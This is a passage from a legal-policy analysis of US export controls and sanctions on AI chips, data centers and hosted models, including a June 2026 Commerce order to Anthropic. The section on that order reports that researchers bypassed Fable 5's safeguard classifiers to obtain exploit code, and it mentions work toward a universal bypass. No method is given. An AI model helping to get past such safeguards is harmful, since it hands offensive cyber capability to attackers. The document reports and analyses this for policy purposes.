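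BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond by restricting imports, tightening chip licensing or lowering their status in the export control system.

BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The rule also reduces the ways of showing this when the chip's designer is in a country where AI chips need a license. Without that change, a Chinese company could more easily have its own AI chips made abroad, for example through a design office in Singapore, instead of renting Nvidia's.

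### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters say the rule closes an obvious gap. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed an end to loopholes that China "has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Stopping a Chinese company from buying chips for a building in Johor made little sense while it could rent the same chips in the same building from someone else. CSIS had earlier said that Chinese companies' use of intermediaries raised doubts about whether the United States could enforce its controls in the long run.

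The industry's immediate worry is liability. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues in the public comments.

The threshold seems low for a rule that BIS justifies mainly by the training of advanced models. BIS could reply that many small clusters add up, and that a company can fine-tune or run a dangerous model with far less computing power than it takes to train one. This is a reasonable defense, but it applies equally to data centers in the United States, which the rule does not cover.

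The rule is also in tension with the administration's own policy on chip sales. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licenses to sell certain advanced chips to buyers in China, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). One condition limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China creates ambiguity and helps Chinese developers build better frontier models. A Chinese company may now get H200s in Shanghai under one license policy, while a data center operator in Johor needs a license under another to rent it 800 of them. The rental would be easier to supervise than the sale, because the US government can see and control more of what happens in Johor than in Shanghai.

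Southeast Asian countries stand to lose investment. American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to the region, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore's government said only that it was studying the details. Garekar thought the rule could "snuff out" the region's data center boom. Garcia Herrero expects the data centers' financiers and Chinese AI companies to be among the losers.

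How much the rule will hurt data centers depends mostly on how BIS handles license applications. If it approves most of them with conditions on who may use the chips, the data centers will face delays and paperwork but keep many of their customers. If it refuses them or leaves them undecided, operators that built for Chinese demand will have to find other tenants. In the five countries, a local operator will need a license for new chips even after it finds those tenants. Congress may tighten the controls further. According to Wen, lawmakers were trying in November to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

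## Orders addressed to one company: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The data center rule applies to anyone who supplies advanced chips, but BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's two newest models, to any foreign person. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same night, and Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30.

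### How an is-informed letter works

Several end-use controls in part 744 let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license it would not otherwise need. Under section 744.22, BIS can inform a company "individually by specific notice" that certain exports require a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that the items will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) has a similar clause in a section on exports to military users, and section 744.23 has one for supercomputers and chipmaking.

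BIS only has to find a risk to issue an is-informed letter, which is much easier than proving diversion. The company then needs a license for every transaction the letter describes, even with a long-trusted customer. Unlike the ordinary end-use controls, this requirement doesn't depend on what the company knows.

Section 744.22 doesn't specify which official must sign an individual notice. Some other sections allow only a particular senior BIS official, or someone acting at that official's direction, to give one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic.

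The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) distinguishes is-informed letters from milder warnings such as "red flag" letters. In a red flag letter, BIS tells a company that one of its customers may have unlawfully passed on the same type of item before. The company can still sell to that customer if it resolves the doubt. A company that receives an is-informed letter must have a license, however good its own checks are. BIS states in each is-informed letter what needs a license, how to apply and how it will review applications. It punishes a breach like any other export violation.

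A letter takes effect at once because BIS is applying a power already in its regulations, and ECRA doesn't require it to invite comments first. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, since it binds only the company that receives it. Competitors can keep selling similar products until they get letters of their own. Customers find out if the company tells them or somebody leaks the letter, as happened in June, when Bloomberg and Reuters both obtained copies within four days.

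### Earlier letters to chip and software companies

In August 2022, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the government required licenses to send their most advanced AI chips to China. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make chipmaking tools, received letters that year about Chinese factories producing advanced chips. In October 2022, BIS published a rule that applied similar restrictions to the whole industry.

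Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that on April 9, 2025, the government had imposed a license requirement on exports of the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

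A month later BIS sent letters requiring Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip design software, to get licenses for their sales to China. It withdrew the letters in early July 2025, when the United States and China reached a trade understanding. So BIS had already shown that it could impose and cancel a requirement by letter within a few weeks, without publishing a rule.

These letters all concerned China or other arms-embargoed countries, and products that companies clearly export. The letter to Anthropic covered every country, and for most users it concerned a hosted model that stayed on the company's machines.

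### From the release to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

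Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so Anthropic also needed a license to give its own foreign engineers in California access to the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

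The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

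On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the next day, and talks continued almost daily.

In the second letter, on June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He removed the license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 organizations, including large companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed under the original requirement. Lutnick also kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according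 to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

It is strange that American organizations needed this exemption, because a company formed under US law is not a foreign person. Anthropic needed no license to let such a company's American staff use Mythos 5 in the United States. The June 12 requirement applied only to the company's foreign employees and to its staff in other countries. In practice, though, the annex became the list of who could have the model at all. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic as confirming that the government had approved deployment to a "set of U.S. organizations", which suggests that domestic use required approval, but export control law gives Commerce no power to approve domestic sales between Americans.

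On June 30, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer required a license. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable 5 went back online on July 1.

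### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave little explanation beyond the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account from the administration's side in a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Sacks considered any failure of the safeguards serious because Fable is Mythos with safeguards added, so anyone who gets past them can use Mythos.

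Anthropic gave its first account within hours, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and that making every developer recall a model over one such bypass would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

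Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the report that reached the government to Amazon researchers. Using their technique, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

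The two accounts are mostly compatible on what the bypass produced but differ on what it proved. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the next technique, which was Sacks's concern. Before the launch, according to thezvi, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a substantial bypass and reported progress toward a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal bypass, though it expected someone eventually would.

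It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Neither of the company's statements directly addresses Sacks's claim. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact about the bypass, Anthropic had at most a few hours to respond. Semafor also reported a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit an export control better than the bypass does, because it is about who received the model.

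Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War, which had blacklisted it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. That casts some doubt on the government's account, though the special access that Mythos partners had could explain some of the difference in treatment.

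### The power over emerging technologies

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), an ECRA provision on emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the power it grants. The expert presumably meant the power to restrict a technology by letter, since BIS had already added some emerging technologies to the Commerce Control List by published rule.

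The text in the U.S. Code clearly allows a letter. It directs the Secretary to control certain technology, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The difficulty is that the technology must have been "identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

Subsection (a) requires a continuing process, led by the President with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments, to identify technologies essential to national security. The departments must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a public notice and comment period. Read as a whole, the section seems to treat an interim control as one that applies after the departments have identified a technology and before BIS has written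 permanent rules for it. The government has not pointed to any published identification of Mythos 5, Fable 5 or frontier models in general.

Commerce could reply that it already held the required comment period in 2018, and that the law doesn't demand another for each new product. In November of that year, BIS asked for public comments on possible emerging technologies, and its list included artificial intelligence, with neural networks as an example. An interim control would also be of little use in an emergency if the government first had to wait for comments. But in 2018 BIS was asking the public which technologies within some very broad fields it should identify. Listing a field for comment is not the same as finding that a particular technology in it is essential to national security.

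Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made this ground harder to defend in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said that an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This fairly describes section 744.22, which does not mention those departments, but section 4817 requires all three to take part in identifying the technology. Commerce would therefore have to show that they had done so before June 12.

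Section 4817 also requires the Secretary of Commerce to consider which countries already face export restrictions, and a technology's likely uses and users, when choosing how strictly to control it. Lutnick's letter applied worldwide and imposed the same requirement on Canada as on North Korea.

The Secretary also may not use this power over anything that IEEPA exempts from sanctions, including "informational materials". Harvard Law Review describes export controls as lacking this limit, but section 4817 incorporates it by reference. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is as unsettled here as in sanctions law.

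### A military-intelligence control applied to everyone

The other ground, section 744.22(b), requires no earlier identification. It covers any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, so it avoids most of the problems with section 4817. It still requires an export, reexport or transfer, and letting someone use a hosted model may not count as any of these. But it applies only if the risk concerns military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few heavily embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

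Commerce used this section to restrict all foreign nationals, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as odd. A worldwide requirement is easier to defend than the essay suggests, because goods and services often reach a forbidden user through a third country. BIS could reasonably require a license for GPUs going to Malaysia if it feared they would end up with Chinese military intelligence. A hosted model is even easier to divert, since an intelligence officer in Beijing can open an account with a French address and a borrowed credit card. If Anthropic couldn't tell this officer from a real French customer, BIS had some reason to restrict customers in France too.

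The argument is much weaker for people whom Anthropic could identify. The company knew who its foreign employees and Glasswing partners were, and some of those employees were probably working on the safeguards the government wanted it to fix. Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to require a license for "specific exports", a phrase that would exclude almost nothing if it allowed a letter covering every export to every foreign person. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later, in effect accepting that it could separate at least some people from the risk.

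Commerce probably could show that the risk existed. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding a factual basis, although it calls the worldwide scope unprecedented. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind, but this matters less than critics have suggested. Breaking into a foreign ministry's computers might fall outside the regulation's narrow definition of a military-intelligence use, but BIS can also act on a risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence end user, regardless of the intended use.

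Section 744.22 is poorly suited to a general ban, as its licensing policy shows. BIS reviews license applications under the section with a presumption of denial, including those that follow an is-informed letter. That presumption makes sense if the likely customer is Russia's GRU, but under the June order it would also have applied to an application to serve a hospital in Toronto that wanted Fable 5 to summarize medical papers. Anthropic would have had to describe in that application everything it knew about the military-intelligence use.

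Lutnick may have cited both grounds because each lacks a restriction that the other has. Section 4817 isn't limited to particular countries, and section 744.22(b) doesn't depend on an identification process. But citing both does not remove the conditions on either. The government could more easily defend a narrower letter under section 744.22(b), covering new foreign accounts that the company could not verify or uses of the model for cyber operations.

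### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

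The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the notice process in section 4817. Subsection (a) contains the notice requirement, but the members mistakenly cited a paragraph that lists factors for setting the level of control. They requested answers by June 26, the day Commerce sent its second letter to Anthropic.

Kessler answered some of these questions at the July hearing. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is in another part of Commerce, but did not say what CAISI had found before June 12. If CAISI had found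 Fable's safeguards weak, that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later report that CAISI thought them extraordinarily strong, unless its researchers changed their minds after more testing.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Companies can, however, read a regulation before they launch a product. Anthropic learned of its license requirement three days after the launch.

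### What the withdrawal left open

Commerce did not give up its legal position. Lutnick wrote on June 30 that a license was "no longer required", which implies that one had been required before. BIS could still send a similar letter on the same two grounds. An Anthropic customer called Legion had sued over the order a week before the withdrawal, and that case was one way a court might have tested those grounds.

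The status of Anthropic's commitments is also unclear. BIS can penalize a company that breaches the conditions of a license, but the June 30 letter removed the need for a license. Breaking a promise recorded in the letter is therefore probably not an export violation in itself, though a false statement to BIS could be. Commerce's obvious remedy would be to restore the license requirement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce, which seems about right because Commerce can end it by letter.

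The government also continued to influence the release of Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended. When Anthropic announced that the controls had ended, it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. It no longer needed permission from BIS, except for partners that the ordinary export controls would cover.

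On June 26, before the dispute was over, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release in the following weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI is not known to have received an is-informed letter, and the government may not have needed to send one after what had happened to Anthropic.

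The request followed the pattern of an executive order President Trump had signed on June 2, which directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers now knew BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they stayed outside the framework. A developer can still decline to take part, but it now risks receiving a letter on the evening after its launch.

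The voluntary framework does not specify what would trigger such a letter. Anthropic has proposed a scale that would partly fill this gap, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale would give officials and companies specific criteria to argue about, but it would not bind BIS, and the companies writing it would themselves be subject to it.

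Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the temporary 0Y521 series to replace private letters with a published control once it had identified the technical features that concerned it. Kessler told the committee in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published a rule on when a hosted model needs a license, and no similar letter to another AI developer has become public. Recipients can keep these letters private, so the absence of a public one is only weak evidence that BIS hasn't sent others.

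## Sanctions law: when hosting is a prohibited service

In its June order to Anthropic, Commerce assumed that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export, a point lawyers still dispute. Sanctions law mostly avoids this dispute because it forbids supplying services, as well as goods, to certain people and places. A company that answers a customer's prompts or rents the customer a GPU supplies a service, whether or not any technology reaches the customer.

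IEEPA's blocking power applies to property in which foreigners have an interest. OFAC's regulations define property to include "services of any nature whatsoever". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that definition in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a case about cryptocurrency software. It accepted that people can own rights in a service, as a homeowner owns a right to trash collection. On that reasoning, a cloud customer owns a right to computing time.

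Because civil liability under sanctions law is strict, OFAC can also fine a provider for serving a blocked person it had never heard of.

### Blocked persons and the 50 percent rule

A blocked person is an individual, company or government body whose property US persons must freeze. OFAC names most blocked persons on its Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). The Government of Iran is blocked as a whole, so a provider can't assume that an Iranian ministry missing from the list is an acceptable customer.

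Thompson Hine's *Department of the Treasury Announces Further Sanctions on Iran* explains that US persons must report frozen property to OFAC and generally can't deal with a blocked person without a license or an exemption. A cloud company whose customer becomes blocked must therefore close the account and freeze any prepaid credit instead of refunding it. The customer's stored files and trained models are arguably frozen property too, so the company would be wise to ask OFAC before returning them.

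The freeze extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. If two blocked brothers own 30 and 25 percent of a shipping company, it is blocked, even though neither has a majority and the company isn't on any list. Ownership is tested at each level of a chain, so if a blocked person owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of a software firm, the software firm is blocked, although that person's economic share in it is only 30 percent. Control alone doesn't make a company blocked. A blocked executive can run a company in which blocked persons own 49 percent without the company being blocked, but a provider still can't sign a contract with that executive.

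Blocking restricts much more than BIS's Entity List does. An American company can generally rent computing time to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, but it can't sell even a chatbot subscription to Hengli Petrochemical, a Chinese oil refiner that OFAC has blocked.

A provider may have to cut off one person within an organization it can otherwise serve. In February 2025, President Trump authorized sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court, and OFAC blocked its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected, but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true because the sanctions prohibited services to Khan, regardless of who paid for the account, but did not then block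 the court itself.

That meant Microsoft could still lawfully serve the court, but the episode alarmed European governments that depend on American software. The court later said it would replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product. In August 2026, OFAC made further designations connected with the court and issued a related general license, according to CUS's *US Treasury Report*.

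### The embargoed territories

As of late 2026, the United States embargoes Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine: Crimea and the areas that Russia's proxies declared the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. A provider generally can't serve residents of these places, even those who aren't on any sanctions list.

RegAlert's *Publication of Iran-Related Web General Licenses U and V* (2026) describes two licenses, published in June, that exclude transactions involving people in North Korea, Cuba or certain Ukrainian regions. *Sanctions 2026* (Connor, McAllister and colleagues, 2026) describes a waiver for Iran's oil trade that ran from June 22 to August 21, after a fragile peace deal. The waiver did not help cloud companies. Three days after it ended, Treasury began a new sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast.

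Syria is no longer on the list. President Trump ended the main Syria sanctions program in 2025, and the State Department removed the country's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism on August 24, 2026, according to an OFAC notice in Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026). Some Syrians remain blocked individually, but the rule behind rejecting every Syrian address is out of date.

The Iran rules bind US persons and also foreign companies that Americans own or control. They therefore cover an American-owned provider formed under Malaysian law, even though BIS's controls on support by US persons do not.

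A foreign provider with no American owners can still be sanctioned for serving Iran. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OFAC identified Iran's technology sector as a target, along with digital assets, gold, aviation and shipping. Baker McKenzie explains that OFAC can now block anyone who knowingly takes part in a significant transaction involving one of these sectors, even if the transaction has no connection to the United States. A GPU-rental firm in Dubai with a large Iranian software company as a customer could therefore be put on the SDN List, and would then struggle to buy American chips or software.

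### Cloud services to Russia

Russia is not under a general embargo. OFAC instead forbids particular services there, and one of its prohibitions names cloud computing.

On June 12, 2024, OFAC issued a determination under Executive Order 14071, which lets Treasury choose categories of service that Americans may not supply to Russia. The Federal Register notice lists two: information technology (IT) consultancy and design services, and IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software or design and manufacturing software. The prohibition took effect that September. OFAC applies it to anyone who supplies these services from the United States, and to US persons anywhere, if the recipient is located in Russia. It also covers indirect supply, so a provider can't avoid it by routing a service through a reseller in Kazakhstan.

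Companies use enterprise management software to run their operations. Orrick's *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* lists resource planning, customer relationship management and business intelligence among the types covered. A Russian manufacturer therefore can't use an American cloud service to manage its customer accounts. But a Russian company that rents GPUs to train a language model is not obviously using either kind of covered software, so the determination doesn't clearly forbid the rental.

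A provider supplies cloud-based business intelligence if it connects its model to a Russian retailer's sales records and sells the result as an analytics tool. A general chatbot doesn't become enterprise management software merely because an office worker uses it to write letters.

A coding model is riskier because it may fall under IT consultancy, which Orrick defines as technical expertise to solve a client's problems in using software, hardware or a whole computer system. A model that diagnoses why a Russian company's database keeps crashing provides something very like that. The category also includes design, and an agent may plan and write an entire application. A provider could argue that OFAC had human consultants in mind and that subscribing to a tool is different from hiring an expert. That argument is reasonable when a programmer asks for help with a few lines of code, but weaker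 when a company hands whole projects to an agent.

According to JD Supra, the determination excludes services for software that can go to Russia without an export license. This exclusion is easy to apply to an ordinary program, but for a hosted model, it isn't clear whether the relevant software is the model, the programs that run it or the customer's own software that the model is repairing.

### Communication tools in Iran

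By contrast, the Iran rules forbid nearly every service unless OFAC has allowed it. The most important permission for online companies is a general license in section 560.540 of the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations. Anyone who meets its conditions can use it without applying. OFAC issued the previous version, General License D-2, in September 2022 to help Iranians get around censorship and surveillance. The present version replaced it in May 2024.

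Section 560.540 permits free and paid services that are "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and the software that supports them. OFAC (2024) gives chat, email, social networking, video conferencing, online learning platforms and automated translation as examples. The software must be EAR99, belong to a lightly controlled category of mass-market encryption software, or be published and therefore outside the EAR. The license does not cover most services to the Iranian government, or web hosting for commercial entities in Iran.

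OFAC also permits the cloud services behind these tools. If a Canadian company uses an American company's servers to offer Iranians a virtual private network (VPN), the American company must check, using information it gets in the ordinary course of business, that the Canadian company is not blocked and offers a permitted kind of service. It doesn't have to ask what each Iranian uses the VPN for. If the Canadian company offers payroll software instead, the American company must consider whether it is supporting a prohibited export.

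The license mentions chat, but a chatbot isn't obviously a way to exchange communications, since the user isn't talking to another person. A developer has two better arguments. OFAC lists automated translation, and many people use chatbots to translate. OFAC has also decided that word-processing and other productivity software qualifies because it enables communication, and a chatbot that helps an Iranian student write an email is much like a word processor that corrects her grammar.

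The main obstacle is that a general-purpose model does many other things. OFAC says a software bundle qualifies as a whole only if every program in it does, and any program that doesn't qualify needs its own license or exemption. If an assistant can translate letters, calculate payroll and write programs, its developer can't remove the last two abilities as easily as a software company can leave two programs out of a package. The developer could filter requests or offer Iranians a model for translation only.

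Coding models don't fit well under the license in section 560.540. OFAC says it will consider individual applications to supply software development tools to Iranians who want to build their own anti-censorship apps. Suppliers wouldn't need to apply if the section already covered such tools.

The table applies the two sets of rules to a private customer who isn't blocked. It leaves aside the exemption for informational materials, which might protect some answers.

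| Use | Customer in Russia | Customer in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| General writing help | Probably allowed | Arguable, by analogy with productivity software |
| Coding | Risky, because it resembles IT consultancy or design | Probably needs a license |
| Sales analysis or payroll | Prohibited as a cloud service for enterprise management software, unless the exclusion applies | Needs a license |
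| Raw computing power | Probably allowed, except to run the listed kinds of software | Allowed only to support permitted tools |

OFAC can quickly change the rules in the Iran column. In *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), OFAC suspended nine authorizations between August 24 and September 8, including one that let American universities teach Iranians online. It did not suspend section 560.540, but Steptoe notes in *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* that OFAC can narrow or revoke a general license with little notice.

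When no general license fits, a company can apply to OFAC for a specific license, which covers only the company that receives it. In July 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, cut off private repositories and paid accounts for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, but kept public repositories available. Some Iranian developers lost access to their own unpublished work without warning. GitHub then applied for a specific license, and in January 2021 it restored full service to Iran.

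A model repository would now find it much harder to get the same treatment. In *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), OFAC announced that it would apply a presumption of denial to applications for specific Iran licenses, except where the law requires a license or in circumstances such as a risk to life.

### What OFAC has penalized

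No public OFAC settlement appears to involve a hosted AI model. OFAC's cases against software and internet companies mostly concern their failure to use information they already had or could easily have collected.

Microsoft paid OFAC about $2.98 million in April 2023 over 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019. It had supplied software and services worth about $12.1 million to blocked persons and to users in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Crimea. Most of the apparent violations involved Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft sold through resellers and often didn't learn who the final customer was. Its screening also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters and subsidiaries owned by blocked persons. In one case, employees of its Russian subsidiary used a false name to get an order through after Microsoft had rejected the customer. Microsoft paid BIS a further $347,631 for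 related export violations.

The closest precedent for a hosted service is the case of the German software company SAP, which paid OFAC $2.13 million in 2021 for selling software and cloud subscriptions that people used in Iran. Some customers were companies outside Iran that gave their Iranian employees access to SAP's American cloud services. SAP's own auditors had warned it years earlier that it was not checking the location of users' IP addresses.

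Amazon's July 2020 settlement was for only $134,523. Customers in Crimea, Iran and Syria had bought low-value goods and services on its websites. Amazon's software screened for "Crimea" but missed "Krimea", and did not recognize Yalta as a Crimean city. It also failed to stop orders for Iranian embassies in other countries.

All three companies reported their violations voluntarily, and OFAC did not consider the cases egregious, both of which sharply reduce a penalty. In September 2026, an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230, more than ten times Amazon's penalty, for advising a leading Iranian software company. OFAC called that case egregious and noted that the individual had not voluntarily reported it. The same reasoning would count against a provider that knew its model was helping a blocked company and did not report it.

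### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of informational materials "directly or indirectly". The exemption applies whether or not the trade is commercial and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". It covers, for example, publications, films, photographs, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds. It excludes some materials that export control law restricts for reasons such as national security.

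Two courts applied the amendment to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020. President Trump had used IEEPA against TikTok that August, and Commerce had then forbidden American companies to distribute it in app stores or host it. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app store ban in September and the remaining restrictions in December. Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked the hosting restrictions in October, in a suit by three TikTok creators.

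The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. Both judges replied that a hosting ban would indirectly regulate informational materials, because it would stop users from sharing videos and photographs across borders. Nichols also relied on an exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The Biden administration revoked the order in 2021 and dropped the appeals, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Congress restricted TikTok in 2024 through a statute that did not depend on IEEPA.

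Published weights have a fairly good claim to the exemption. A weights file is finished information that anyone can copy, and Congress named CD-ROMs, which often carried software, in the exemption. OFAC excludes software subject to the EAR from the exemption, but published weights are outside the EAR.

On the other hand, weights are a working part of a machine, and nobody reads or looks at them, unlike the films and posters on Congress's list. OFAC also seems to think that software needs permission even when it is published, because section 560.540 expressly permits some published software, which would be unnecessary if all of it were exempt. But agencies sometimes permit things that are already legal, to reassure people, so section 560.540 isn't conclusive evidence.

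A model's answers look much more like the examples in the statute, since they are mostly text and pictures. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion, the customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. But OFAC's regulations exempt only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction, and the provider produces each answer on request. An American publisher may sell an Iranian a finished book but may not write one for him on commission. Advertising is likewise exempt only if it is "copy-ready".

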